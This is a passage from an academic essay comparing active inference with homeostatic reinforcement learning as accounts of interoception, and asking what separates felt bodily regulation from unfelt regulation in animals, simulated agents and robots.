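In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston explain this without a separate habit system. They describe a single hierarchy that produces both habits and plans. Its upper levels predict distant outcomes, and its lower levels predict the sensations of pressing. Overtraining gives the lower levels so much precision that the upper levels can no longer influence them, even though the upper levels represent the food as not worth having.

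Interoceptive active inference uses no reward prediction errors. Its prediction errors produce movement directly, through the reflexes, whereas errors in most reinforcement learning models only change what the agent learns. This seems to be a real difference in mechanism, but a homeostatic learner need not rely on habits. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version that learns the outcome of each action and works out the reward from its current needs, so it would stop pressing a lever for food as soon as it was full.

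The two frameworks also interpret dopamine differently. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston treat it as precision, roughly the animal's confidence in what it is about to do, rather than as a reward prediction error. In their simulated T-shaped maze, a cue shows which arm contains a reward. The dopamine response moves from the reward to the cue as the agent learns, but a reward prediction error would do the same.

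A cue that reliably means "no food today" probably wouldn't distinguish the theories, because it would lower expected reward and presumably also confidence in reaching *preferred* outcomes, which Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston link to dopamine. This is so even though the cue could make an animal more certain that resting is best. To separate the theories, an experimenter would need to change confidence in reaching preferred outcomes while keeping expected reward fixed.

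### Three views of the relationship

Keramati and Gutkin see the theories as belonging to different levels of description, with the free energy theory specifying the problem an organism solves and homeostatic reinforcement learning specifying a procedure for solving it. The free energy theory does not need a concept of reward, but their learner must compute a reward to regulate its body.

That division is only approximate. The Cape Town foragers also have a detailed procedure, with tables of counts and a three-step search. Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is about what their agent achieves, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

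Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston treat reward learning as part of active inference, with prior preferences replacing reward. They also think their account goes beyond drive reduction, because goals can become partly independent of the needs that gave rise to them. For example, someone may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry. A standard reinforcement learner can also acquire such goals, since anything that reliably precedes the relief of a need gains value, but that value would normally fade once relief stopped following.

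Morville, Friston and colleagues argue in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* that active inference avoids weaknesses in the alternatives, including circular definitions and "unprincipled drive functions". This criticism is harder to sustain if drive is surprise plus a constant, because an arbitrary drive function then translates into an arbitrary preference distribution. The distribution is more principled than the drive function only if there is an independent way to determine its probabilities.

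Reviewers have tended to keep the approaches separate. Hulme and colleagues concentrate on homeostatic reinforcement learning and present active inference and explicit limits on survival as possible ways around its problems. *Interpreting Anxiety Disorders From the Perspective of Interoceptive Computational Models* summarises a 2021 model by Petzschner and colleagues with three components, one that constructs a representation of the body, one that guides the response, and one that updates the body's expected state. A reward learner could apparently guide the response while Bayesian inference constructed the representation, which would make the frameworks parts of one system.

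Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, object to the models in both reviews. They say that existing models cover either how actions are chosen but not how the body carries them out, or how the body is controlled but not where the commands come from. They also reject fixed setpoints, since many bodily variables can drift within a *settling range* without provoking a response. Both frameworks can represent such a range, homeostatic reinforcement learning as a flat stretch of the drive function and active inference as a set of equally probable states. The first objection also applies to both frameworks and is harder to answer.

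### Neurons that change before the blood does

Evidence from the brain could show which calculation animals perform. In 2015 Chen and colleagues found that hunger-related neurons in the mouse hypothalamus change their activity within seconds of the mouse detecting food, before it eats any. In 2016 Zimmerman and colleagues reported that thirst neurons become less active while a mouse is drinking, well before the water changes its blood. Eating makes these neurons more active, which anticipates the thirst that the meal will cause.

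These neurons can't simply be signalling the current deficit, so the simplest homeostatic learner, whose drive depends only on the body's present state, does not predict their behaviour. But Keramati and Gutkin's model already includes an estimate, $\hat{K}$, of how a mouthful will change the body's state, and the neurons might signal $D(H + \hat{K})$, the drive the animal will have once it has absorbed the meal. For the hunger neurons, the estimate would have to begin at the sight or smell of food instead of its taste. The model would then have to explain why the mouse keeps eating after its hunger signal has dropped.

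Active inference fits these results more naturally, because it describes the brain as forecasting bodily needs. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston had written that animals act well before they sense low blood sugar. However, active inference could also have explained neurons that followed the blood exactly, by treating their activity as a prediction error about the current state. The findings therefore support anticipation in general more than active inference in particular.

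Livneh and colleagues extended the evidence to the insular cortex in 2020. In hungry or thirsty mice, a cue for food or water briefly shifted insular activity towards its pattern in sated mice, as if predicting the effect of eating or drinking. When they stimulated hunger or thirst neurons in sated mice, the mice again responded to cues by seeking food or water, but the background activity in their insula still matched a sated body.

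One would expect this forecast from a generative model of the body. A homeostatic learner could make the same forecast if it had a model, but not if it were purely habitual. Yoshida and colleagues describe an intermediate agent that has a model of how its own needs will change but not of where resources are, and remark that "we can all predict when we will be hungry".

The behaviour of the stimulated mice did not match their insular activity, which is harder to explain with any theory that uses a single state as both the estimate of the body and the motive for action. Homeostatic reinforcement learning separates the bodily reading from the drive, and planning versions of active inference separate beliefs from preferences, so either could accommodate the result. The experiment measured behaviour and neural firing, so it does not show whether the mice felt hungry.

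Researchers in both traditions also cite links between bodily signals and dopamine. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that changes in internal state alter dopamine signals in ways compatible with homeostatic reward. Morville and colleagues propose that hypothalamic neurons projecting to dopamine cells adjust those cells' activity according to predicted energy needs over a range of timescales. Such a circuit would be useful to either kind of agent.

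### What a theory of feeling can distinguish

In continuous time, Laurençon and colleagues define reward as the rate at which drive falls. If drive is surprise plus a constant, this is also the rate at which surprise falls. For an agent that senses its body perfectly, free energy equals surprise, so the reward is the rate at which free energy falls, which Joffily and Coricelli call valence. Anyone who accepts this definition of valence as an account of felt pleasure in an active inference agent would have to accept it for this homeostatic learner too.

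Solms would deny feeling to both agents in that case, because neither is uncertain about its body. If their readings are noisy, a reward learner that plans over beliefs has the same uncertainty as an active inference agent. The only remaining difference is active inference's bonus for information, which the August forager lacked. If Solms's theory applies to that forager, it is hard to see how it could exclude a reward learner with the same beliefs, needs and planner.

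Seth's account also separates agents within each framework, because it ties feeling to predictions of how different actions would affect the body. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston similarly describe hunger as including both an inference that blood sugar is low and a belief that acting in a certain way will prevent signals of low blood sugar. A homeostatic learner has such a belief if it predicts the outcome of each action, but not if it stores only the value of each action.

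A theory could still distinguish two agents that make identical choices, for instance because one simulates its future and the other looks up an answer. Describing one agent in terms of "reward" and the other in terms of "preference" is not enough to distinguish them.

Hedonic place preference, the test in which zebrafish return to the place where they received a drug, does not distinguish the frameworks either. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an ordinary place preference, in which their agent learned to favour the less risky of two compartments. A hedonic version needs only a wrong $\hat{K}$. For example, a learner might be 3 units short of food in a box with a sweetener at one end. The sweetener provides no food, but the learner estimates that each taste provides one unit.

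Each taste of sweetener earns a reward of 5 and leaves the deficit at 3, so the next taste earns 5 again. Real food would earn 5, then 3, then 1, and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless supply of sweetener is worth 50 and the real meal about 8.5, so the learner would choose the sweetener even with real food at the other end of the box. If its body used up energy in the meantime, each taste would earn more, 7 at a deficit of 4 and 9 at a deficit of 5. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that reward-seeking is guaranteed to protect the body only when $\hat{K}$ is right on average. If the learner corrected its estimate after each taste, using the rule from Uchida and colleagues, the preference would fade.

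So the learner would pass the test, at least for a while, without any uncertainty about its body. In this it closely resembles the second zombie that Solms and colleagues describe, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as food. But the resemblance depends on how the designer represents $\hat{K}$. Suppose the designer replaced the single wrong number with a probability distribution over what the sweetener might provide, made the readings of hunger noisy, and let the learner plan with both. The learner would still compute rewards from drive but would no longer match the description of the zombie, and Solms and colleagues would have the same reason to attribute feeling to it as to their own agent.

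## What separates felt regulation from regulation without feeling

If the choice between reward and preference does not determine which agents feel, something else must, and sleep offers evidence about what that is. Cortisol rises in the hours before someone's usual waking time. The heart, lungs and blood vessels keep adjusting all night, even during dreamless sleep from which people wake with nothing to report. The philosopher Ignacio Cea argues from this kind of regulation in *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood*. Seth and Tsakiris had traced the feeling of being a body to the brain's predictions of how autonomic adjustments will change its bodily signals. But the sleeping brain presumably still makes such predictions, since it still regulates the body in advance, so they can't be enough to make the body felt.

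One way to resist Cea's objection is to deny that dreamless sleep is unconscious. In *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, Thompson revisits a debate in classical Indian philosophy in which the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools held that consciousness is present in dreamless sleep and the Nyāya school held that it is absent. Advaita philosophers argued that people who wake up and say they slept well and knew nothing are remembering this, so they must have experienced it at the time. Nyāya philosophers replied that people infer it from feeling rested and having no memories of the night. Cea's objection doesn't really depend on who was right, because people who are awake don't feel their blood pressure being corrected either.

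Regulation can also become felt when a sleeper wakes. When carbon dioxide builds up in a sleeper's blood, they breathe more deeply without waking, but if it keeps building up, they wake, sometimes gasping. This fits Solms's view that people feel a need only when automatic responses stop meeting it. But waking restores many other things at the same time, so we can't tell from this example which of them the feeling depends on.

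### The thermostat under both descriptions

A thermostat is the limiting case for both kinds of model, because each describes it correctly without adding any part to the device. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 18°C. In active inference, 20°C is the expected temperature. With a precision of 1, free energy is half the squared error, or 2, and warming the room by one degree reduces it to 0.5. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the drive is the squared deviation, or 4, and the same warming produces a reward of 3.

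Whyte and colleagues say much the same of reflexes, which minimise free energy whenever they bring a reading into line with a built-in expectation. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, add that a system can behave as if it minimised free energy without doing the computation. They hold that even a single cell "expects" to be in certain states, but only abstractly and nonconsciously.

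Learning and anticipation do not obviously separate felt regulation from regulation without feeling. Some household thermostats learn when people come home and turn the heating on beforehand, which is allostasis of a sort, but hardly anyone thinks they feel cold. A theory that locates feeling in regulation therefore needs a condition that a thirsty animal meets and these thermostats do not.

### Changing precision and imagining a future

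Cea divides the predictive regulation that Seth and Tsakiris describe into an unconscious kind, which is behaviourally rigid, and a conscious kind. Cea proposes that the conscious kind might also adjust the precision of interoceptive prediction errors in real time and according to context. Suppose the brain expects a heart rate of 70 beats per minute and the signal from the heart indicates 100. If the expectation has three times the precision of the signal, the estimate is 77.5. If the person is climbing a steep path and the brain triples the signal's precision, the estimate rises to 85 for the same signal. A reflex with fixed weights would estimate 77.5 from that signal whether the person was climbing or lying in bed.

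Cea combines this with self-models that are "temporally and counterfactually deep". A self-model has temporal depth if it predicts the body's condition some way ahead, and counterfactual depth if it covers the results of actions the agent may never take. A walker running low on water uses both to work out how thirsty they will be if they turn back now or carry on to the next village. Combining precision with such a self-model makes sense, since precision determines which bodily signal matters at the moment and the agent can use the self-model to work out what it could do about it.

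An electric car could probably meet both conditions. It estimates its remaining charge, and an engineer could make it trust its gauge less in cold weather, predict how much charge it would have left after each of several routes, and choose a route past a charging station. This would be sophisticated regulation of an internal variable, but it would still be odd to say that the car felt its battery running down. Cea is distinguishing two processes in a nervous system and may not mean the conditions to apply to cars. But in that case the distinction also depends on something about nervous systems that Cea doesn't identify in the proposal.

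Feeling also may not need a self-model this deep. The children in Solms's evidence, who were born without a cerebral cortex, seem to enjoy some things and dislike others, and it is hard to believe that they compare possible futures. Severe pain raises a similar doubt in adults, because it leaves little room for thinking about alternatives but is felt no less strongly. Cea can answer that the self-models only have to support "basic future-oriented adaptive behaviors", and that a person in agony still has the capacity even if they are not using it. This helps with both cases, but weakening the requirement also makes it easier for the car to meet.

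### Choosing between alternatives

Corcoran and colleagues also centre their argument on considering alternatives, but as a criterion for cognition. They disagree with accounts that would call bacteria cognitive for changing their activity when conditions change, because flexible behaviour can come from a model limited to the present. In their view, an agent is cognitive only if it can detach from its current situation and infer what would happen in others. They note that perception and learning, in their technical senses, need not involve conscious experience.

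Four years later, Corcoran and Hohwy worked with Whyte and other colleagues to build a similar idea into an account of consciousness. They describe the brain as a hierarchy whose lower levels track continuous quantities, such as motion, and whose upper levels sort the world into distinct alternatives and choose between plans. In their account, a belief becomes conscious where the lower and upper levels meet. It has to change slowly enough to be more than a record of the latest sensory fluctuation, and be precise enough to tell one alternative from another. It must also be able to inform a choice between plans, even if it doesn't do so on a given occasion. The precision required depends on the task, so there is no fixed threshold.

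This gives a fairly natural answer to the problem of sleep. Low levels of the hierarchy could keep regulating the body by reflex while the levels that compare plans are disconnected from them. Whyte and colleagues suggest that this happens in non-REM sleep, when acetylcholine is low and, on their theory, messages between levels lose precision. Their simulation tests a smaller claim about hearing. Awake people show an early brain response when one tone in a sequence is odd and a late response when the whole sequence breaks a pattern. In sleep, the late response disappears and the early one remains.

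Whyte and colleagues simulated this with a model that tracks tones at one level and patterns at the next. To imitate sleep, they made the upper level less certain about how patterns continue from one moment to the next. With two possible patterns, their setting would lower the probability that a pattern continues from 1 to about 0.71. The model's late response almost vanished, but its early response did not. They acknowledge that this does not itself explain why people lose consciousness. The model also has no body to regulate, so it can't show that bodily predictions lose their feeling for the same reason.

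Anyone who uses precision to explain feeling also has to decide whether higher precision makes experience more or less likely. A line held perfectly still relative to a person's eyes fades from view. Solms and colleagues take this as a sign that perfectly predictable things drop out of consciousness, and that perception and emotion both involve felt uncertainty. Whyte and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation for a closely related effect, in which objects at the edge of vision fade while a person stares at one spot. In their account, the eyes cannot move to collect good information about the edge, so the brain's belief about what is there becomes less certain until it no longer supports an experience.

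Uncertainty sustains consciousness on one account and ends it on the other. Both could be right if they concern uncertainty about different things. A thirsty animal may be sure that it is thirsty but unsure where to find water, and perhaps a feeling requires both a precise belief about the need and uncertainty about what to do. That would be a more specific condition than "adjusting precision", but a toothache hurts even when the remedy is obvious, which counts against this condition as it did against felt uncertainty.

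### Monitoring one's own regulation

A different kind of self-model tracks how well regulation is going. Stephan and colleagues proposed in *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016) that a "metacognitive layer" sits above the circuits that regulate the body and forms a belief about their ability to succeed. Suppose an agent starts with no opinion about its ability and then corrects its temperature on eight attempts out of ten. By the usual method of counting, it will estimate a 75% chance of success on the next attempt. If it then fails ten times in a row, the estimate falls to 41%, and resting may become a better choice than trying again.

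Stephan and colleagues use this to explain fatigue and depression. Fatigue would be an early and possibly useful response to persistent bodily errors, as when a sick animal lies still. If the errors continue, the belief that one is ineffective may spread from regulating the body to everything else, leading to depression. This plausibly explains why failing to regulate the body feels the way it does. It is less plausible that feeling anything requires a belief about how well one regulates the body, since someone can be thirsty without any belief about how well they deal with thirst. The account also does not answer Cea's question, because a brain could presumably monitor its own regulation unconsciously.

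Pain asymbolia bears more directly on whether a feeling needs a self. People with this condition report pain in their body that does not seem to be theirs. In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, Philip Gerrans explains the condition by distinguishing several levels of self-model. "Material me" is the single entity that the brain infers as the common source of its bodily signals, and "affective me" is the one for whom things go well or badly. Gerrans attributes asymbolia to low activity in the anterior insula, which he thinks sustains affective me. On his account, the brain predicts that damage to the body will cause distress, and when no distress follows, the pain seems to belong to nobody in particular.

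If that is right, losing part of the self-model removes the urgency of pain but not the experience. This suggests that an affective self-model is necessary for a bodily state to matter to someone, but perhaps not for it to be felt. These patients still have material me and an ordinary sense of their own life story, so their cases don't show that a creature with no self-model at all could feel pain. Gerrans also allows that the brain can represent the self unconsciously, so adding a self-model to a machine would not settle whether the machine felt anything.

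### What experiments on people can show

The most direct evidence that beliefs about the body shape feeling comes from changing those beliefs. In *An interoceptive illusion of effort induced by false heart-rate feedback* (2019), Iodice, Porciello and colleagues had people cycle while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. At the same cycling intensity, people reported more effort when the sound was faster than their real heart rate than when it was accurate, but they did not report less effort when it was slower.

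The experimenters changed the feedback while keeping the work the same, so this is an intervention, and it supports the view that a feeling of effort is partly a guess. But the simplest version of that view doesn't explain why slower feedback did not lower the effort ratings. If a person's bodily signals indicate 120 beats per minute and they give the sound equal weight, hearing 140 should raise their estimate to 130 and hearing 100 should lower it to 110. Perhaps the brain avoids underestimating effort because that mistake is more dangerous, but a precision-weighted average has no term for danger. People may also have adjusted their ratings to what they heard without feeling any different.

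Evidence about interoceptive precision is mostly correlational. In 2020 Ryan Smith and colleagues asked healthy people and psychiatric patients to tap along with their heartbeats, at rest and while holding their breath. They then fitted a model to the taps to estimate how much precision each person assigned to signals from the heart. Whyte and colleagues report that healthy people raised this precision during the breath-hold, but patients with depression, anxiety, eating disorders or substance use disorders did not. A later preregistered study of a large mixed group of patients found the same thing.

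Every participant underwent the breath-hold intervention, but the researchers did not assign people to be patients. The patients' low precision might therefore contribute to their illness, result from it, or reflect something else, such as medication. Tapping also measures how well people detect their heartbeats, not how their bodies feel to them. A later experiment has a similar limit, because the researchers controlled the stomach vibrations it used but not participants' precision. Participants swallowed a capsule that vibrated at different strengths and reported when they noticed it. Those with higher estimated precision had larger brain responses, even though the researchers had not used brain activity to fit the model.

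Injury and disease provide rougher tests of whether emotion depends on signals from the body. If it does, people who lose many of those signals should feel weaker emotions. In 1966 George Hohmann reported that men with spinal cord injuries described weaker anger and fear than before, particularly when the injury was high on the spine. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with such injuries still had intense emotions, in some cases more intense than before. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that disrupts the nervous control of the heart and blood vessels, also still have emotions that are at most somewhat blunted.

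These results count against a strict version of James and Lange's theory. A predictive theory explains them more easily, because the brain could go on predicting a pounding heart that it can no longer produce or sense. But the predictive theory could have explained a loss of emotion just as easily, by saying that the predictions faded without signals to support them. The injuries also don't isolate the effect of losing bodily signals, because they change people's lives as well as their nerves, and the vagus nerve carries signals from many organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord.

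Everyone in these studies was awake and feeling something, so the studies concern what a bodily feeling is like and how strong it is, whereas Cea's proposal is about why there is a feeling at all. Testing that proposal would require changing the precision of bodily signals without changing regulation, then seeing whether a feeling appeared or disappeared.

### Availability, higher-order states and lists of indicators

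Theories of consciousness that did not begin with the body distinguish felt from unfelt regulation in other ways. According to *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when a system with limited capacity makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Blood pressure would go unfelt because only a few circuits use information about it, whereas information about hunger reaches many processes and can interrupt a conversation, bring restaurants to mind and change someone's plans. Under *higher-order theories*, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, so a person would feel hungry only if their brain represented them as hungry.

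Some simulated agents already represent a little of their own workings. In the agent of Hesp and colleagues, valence follows confidence. Whyte and colleagues report that this agent relies on its plans more when valence is positive and less when it is negative, which helped it when the rules of its task reversed. Another agent, by Sandved-Smith and colleagues, infers whether its attention has wandered and can bring it back, and a third level controls how readily it detects the lapse. Both agents have more higher-order structure than the Cape Town foragers, which do not observe their own uncertainty, but neither is a model of hunger or thirst.

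Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, draw 14 "indicator properties" from several theories of consciousness instead of choosing one. On the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, they treat a system as a stronger candidate the more of these properties it has. They updated the approach in 2025. In the 2023 list, the predictive processing indicator is having input modules that use predictive coding. The agency indicator is learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, especially with flexible responses to competing goals. The embodiment indicator is modeling how outputs affect inputs and using that model in perception or control.

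Both kinds of agent do well on the agency indicator because balancing food against water is a clear case of competing goals. Having only a simulated body does not count against an agent on the embodiment indicator, and a robot arm with no needs would satisfy it. No indicator on the list requires an agent to sense or regulate its own condition. For Seth or Solms, the list therefore omits the central issue, whereas a global workspace theorist would say that regulation matters only if its results become widely available within the system.

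### Applying the conditions to both kinds of agent

The table compares three agents: the August forager that directs precision to its greatest need, the simple reward learner that stores a single value for drinking salt water, and a reward learner that plans with a learned model of its body and surroundings.

| Condition | August forager | Salt-water learner | Reward learner that plans with a learned model |
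|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts interoceptive precision in real time | Yes | No | Only if it also estimates how reliable its readings are |
| Compares possible futures | Three steps ahead | No | Yes |
| Represents itself as one entity with several needs | No | No | Not automatically |
| Represents its own uncertainty | No | No | Not automatically |
| Makes needs available to many processes | Barely | No | Depends on what else it does |

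The forager clearly meets the first condition. Grimbly and colleagues found that once its performance had settled, it gave the extra precision to thirst about 49% of the time, to hunger 33% and to suffocation 17%. It meets the condition about possible futures in a limited way. It plans three steps ahead with five possible actions at each step, so it compares 125 sequences and predicts its food and water levels for each. On one difficult layout, an agent with even precision and a correct model of the world failed when it planned three steps ahead and survived when it planned four, though the four-step result comes from a single short run. Planning depth can therefore determine whether such an agent survives, but it would be strange if planning one more step also determined whether the agent felt thirsty.

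Whyte and colleagues' account fits the foragers imperfectly. The foragers' models use only discrete levels, so they have no boundary between continuous and discrete beliefs at which a need could become conscious. If being able to inform plans were the only requirement, every belief would meet it, and the agent would be conscious of hunger, thirst and suffocation together. Solms would say that it feels only the need that has priority. The goal-directed temperature controller that Tschantz and colleagues simulated fits the account better because it joins a planner to a continuous predictive network, although it has only one need. Whyte and colleagues take no position on whether their condition is sufficient for consciousness in systems very unlike us.

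A reward learner could meet the same conditions as the forager. Its reward formula has no term for precision, but the precision of its gauge can still change which need it acts on. Suppose the learner is either 3 units short of water or not short at all, with equal probability, and its gauge reads "short". Drinking one unit is worth 5 if the reading is right and −1 if it is wrong, so drinking is worth 2.9 on average with a gauge that is right 65% of the time and 4.4 with one that is right 90% of the time. If eating is worth 3.5, the learner eats with the less precise gauge and drinks with the more precise one.

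Some reinforcement learning agents can plan, as active inference agents do. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning programs, learns a model of its environment and improves its behaviour by practising on sequences it generates with that model. A designer could add bodily readings to what the model predicts and use the fall in drive as the reward. However, Dreamer generates these sequences during training and afterwards mostly acts on what it has learned. If feeling requires an agent to consider alternatives at the moment of need, a Dreamer agent would have to keep planning while it acts.

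Both kinds of agent lack a self-model. The October forager of Grimbly and colleagues tracks its position and the level of each need, but it has no variable that represents the agent itself. Adding one would be easy but pointless, because hunger and thirst in the grid fall by one unit at every step whatever else happens. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* proposes that the brain infers a single self because doing so helps it predict many bodily signals at once. An infection, for example, can raise a person's temperature, speed up water loss and cause exhaustion, so a model of one sick body predicts all three changes better than separate models of temperature, water and energy. Either kind of agent would have a reason to learn such a self-model only if its needs were connected in the same way.

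## Whether the regulated body must be physical or alive

An infection that affected several needs at once would be easy to add to a simulated body, as would most of the other conditions considered so far, since they concern how an agent processes information about its needs. Seth (2025) doubts that any amount of such processing would be enough for consciousness. He defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, the Cape Town foragers feel nothing however well they plan, because they and their thirst exist only as a program.

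### Rain inside a computer

Seth distinguishes simulating a process from realising it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulation of digestion breaks down no food, because rain and digestion are partly defined by materials and causal powers that the computer lacks. Other processes are computations, so simulating them also realises them. For example, a program that simulates an adding machine really adds. Simulating the brain mechanisms behind thirst is therefore guaranteed to produce thirst only if the right computation is enough for feeling, a view called *computational functionalism*.

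One objection is that a simulated storm would be wet for a simulated person standing in it, and that we call it a mere simulation only because we are outside it. Seth replies that this assumes the simulated person has experiences, which is the point in dispute. The reply is sound, but the comparison with rain can't settle the matter either, because it is convincing only to someone who already thinks that feeling is more like rain than like addition. Seth accepts that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible without disproving it.

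Simulated thirst seems to resemble both simulated rain and simulated addition. The body's shortage of water is like the rain, because a falling number doesn't dry anything out. Controlling the shortage is more like addition, since a thermostat's program really controls the temperature of a house. If the forager's planner ran in a robot with a real tank to keep full, the regulation would be real too. Whether the body has to be real is therefore a separate question from whether the controller has to be made of a particular material.

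Seth also has doubts about the controller. Engineers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any machine, but brains don't seem to have this separation. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

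Time is another difference. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes an argument that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, whereas a digital computation can be paused without affecting it. If someone paused the forager for a week with its water level at 2, the level would still be 2 when the program resumed, and the agent would make the same choices as it would have without the pause. A person who went a week without drinking would probably die. But this compares a paused program with a body whose metabolism is still active. Frozen embryos and bacterial spores can become active again after years with almost no metabolism, so being able to pause something doesn't show that it isn't alive.

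### What Seth grants to robots

Solms and colleagues think that Seth has already conceded most of what they need. They say Seth accepts that robots with real energy and structural needs would be "artificially alive" and have "real artificial consciousness". They also describe everything Seth grounds consciousness in, including active inference and autopoiesis, as "substrate-independent functions".

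Seth concedes much less than that. He writes that physical robots could have "energetic and structural integrity requirements", and that these would involve real though non-biological homeostasis and allostasis, but not *autopoiesis*, a system's continuous production of its own material components and boundary. In a discussion of whether consciousness needs a body, he offers this as an example of how a body might support the right kind of organisation, and he does not say that the robots would feel anything. In the article's main statement of the condition, he presents being "in some relevant sense alive" as necessary for artificial consciousness, without claiming that it is sufficient.

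Solms and colleagues also say that their agent has the "endogenous goals" and "skin in the game" that Seth finds missing from most AI agents. Seth suspects that even physical robots may have only a weak, observer-dependent kind of agency, because their goals come from outside. The foragers' needs and lethal levels also came from outside, since Grimbly and colleagues chose them. But no animal chose its own needs either, so where a goal comes from probably matters less than what happens to the agent when it fails to meet that goal.

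The claim about substrate independence is weakest for autopoiesis. In a footnote, Solms and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Friston as "experimental proof" that autopoiesis can be engineered. The experiment was a computer simulation of interacting particles, so it counts as proof only for someone who already accepts that simulated autopoiesis is autopoiesis.

### From a number to a cell

Bodies differ in how much depends on the variable they regulate. In some, a programmer stops the run when the variable reaches a certain value, while in others the system itself can no longer function.

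| System | What it regulates | What happens if it fails | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager in a grid | A number called "water" | The program ends the episode | The program refills the level and starts again |
| Robot | Battery charge | The motors and processor stop | Someone recharges it |
| Soft robot that can be damaged | The condition of its own material | It becomes worse at looking after itself | Someone mends it |
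| Cell | The reactions that make its parts | It stops making its parts and decays | Nothing is left to restart |

The forager's existence does not depend on its water level. One instruction ends the run at zero, and if a programmer deleted it, the level could fall to −10 while the agent went on planning. The learner of Laurençon, Bhargava and colleagues similarly explored for a while with both of its resources below zero. A programmer could also make the computer switch itself off when the level reached zero. A physical machine would then stop because of the number, but deleting the instruction would again remove the danger and leave everything else working. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an organism's drive is inherent, whereas an AI's goal is an imposed calculation, and that the hardware has no interest in whether the algorithm survives.

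It is also unclear what makes the number a water level. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces a long line of arguments that computation is an abstract, observer-dependent description, while consciousness is intrinsic to certain physical systems. If someone renamed the forager's "water" as "fuel" or "points", the program would run exactly as before. A functionalist can answer that the number counts as a need because of what it does in the program. This is fair for *need* in the functional sense, but it makes the forager's thirst hard to distinguish from a video game character's health bar.

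A robot that draws 20 watts from a real 40 watt-hour battery will stop after two hours, whether or not its code instructs it to. If a faulty gauge shows the battery half full, the robot will behave as though it were half full until it stops. An agent like Metoyer's, which could set its own needs to zero, would gain nothing by resetting the gauge. Even the robot that moved between lamps lacked this physical limit, because its battery readings came from simulated sensors.

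A battery gives a robot a real need for energy, but the robot's existence doesn't depend on meeting that need. A robot with a flat battery is more like a person who has fainted than one who has starved, because its motors, processor and stored program are all intact and someone can recharge it a month later.

In a body that can tear, damage affects the parts that do the regulating. Suppose that each cut removes 10% of a soft robotic hand's remaining grip, and that the robot needs half its original grip to plug itself in. After six cuts it has 53% and can still recharge. After seven it has 48% and can't, so by failing to protect its skin it has lost its energy supply. Man and Damasio wanted soft materials partly because they create this kind of vulnerability. A programmer could write the same loss of grip into a simulation, but in the physical hand nobody sets the rate of damage or can cancel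 it. Even so, a soft robot only has to avoid damage when it acts, and it would last for years in a cupboard because it doesn't have to act in order to exist.

A cell makes itself by turning nutrients into its own membrane and molecular machinery, and the membrane holds together the reactions that produce it. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. If a cell's metabolism fails, its parts decay, and supplying food later will not revive it. Spores are an exception, though a cell has to build the spore first.

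The cell may also have no separate sensor for its own condition. Seth describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane indicates the bacterium's condition. Metabolism generates this voltage and also runs on it, so the signal is part of the energy supply. A warm object held against its sensor could give the cold agent a false reading, but the membrane voltage would be much harder to falsify because the cell lives on it. Lane goes further than Seth in seeing this as a physical basis for feeling even in bacteria.

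### Why making one's own parts might matter

Life once seemed an obvious place to look for an explanation of mind. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes that early AI weakened this connection because it seemed to show that a nonliving machine could do some of what minds do. Computation then replaced life as the concept that was supposed to link the mental and the physical.

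The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for thinking that the regulated body must be alive. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep going in order to exist. In a line that Seth quotes, "to be going is its very existence". Dehydration is therefore bad for an organism whatever anyone else wants from it, whereas a low water level is bad for the forager only because a rule in the program makes it so. Evan Thompson has developed this into the view that mind and life share a basic organisation.

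This account explains well how anything can be at stake for a system. It does not explain feeling, since trees have something at stake too. Thompson has taken seriously the possibility that all living things are sentient, in which case being alive would be enough for feeling. Seth does not endorse that view, so he needs a further connection between staying alive and feeling.

He finds it in the free energy principle. A living thing has to keep itself within a narrow range of states, and the principle holds that systems that do so minimise free energy. The brain's predictions about the body also minimise free energy, so a single process might run from metabolism up to hunger and fear.

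"Free energy" has two meanings. In thermodynamics, it is the energy available to do work, measured in joules. In active inference, it measures how badly a model fits its signals. Seth cites several results that connect the two, including Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. But the same limit applies to a laptop, so the principle doesn't distinguish living things from machines. The two quantities can also change independently. Shivering burns fuel to lower the statistical kind, while warming the sensor lowers it by the same amount using almost no energy. Seth acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means.

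Some researchers who give life the most weight distrust the free energy principle altogether. Seth points to work by Kathryn Nave, and to a paper in which Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer set out tensions between the principle and enactivism, which explains mind through an organism's activity in its world. One difference concerns boundaries. A Markov blanket is only a statistical boundary, whereas a membrane is a physical one that the cell has to keep making. The forager would meet the requirement if feeling required only a Markov blanket, but no robot discussed so far would meet it if feeling required a self-made boundary.

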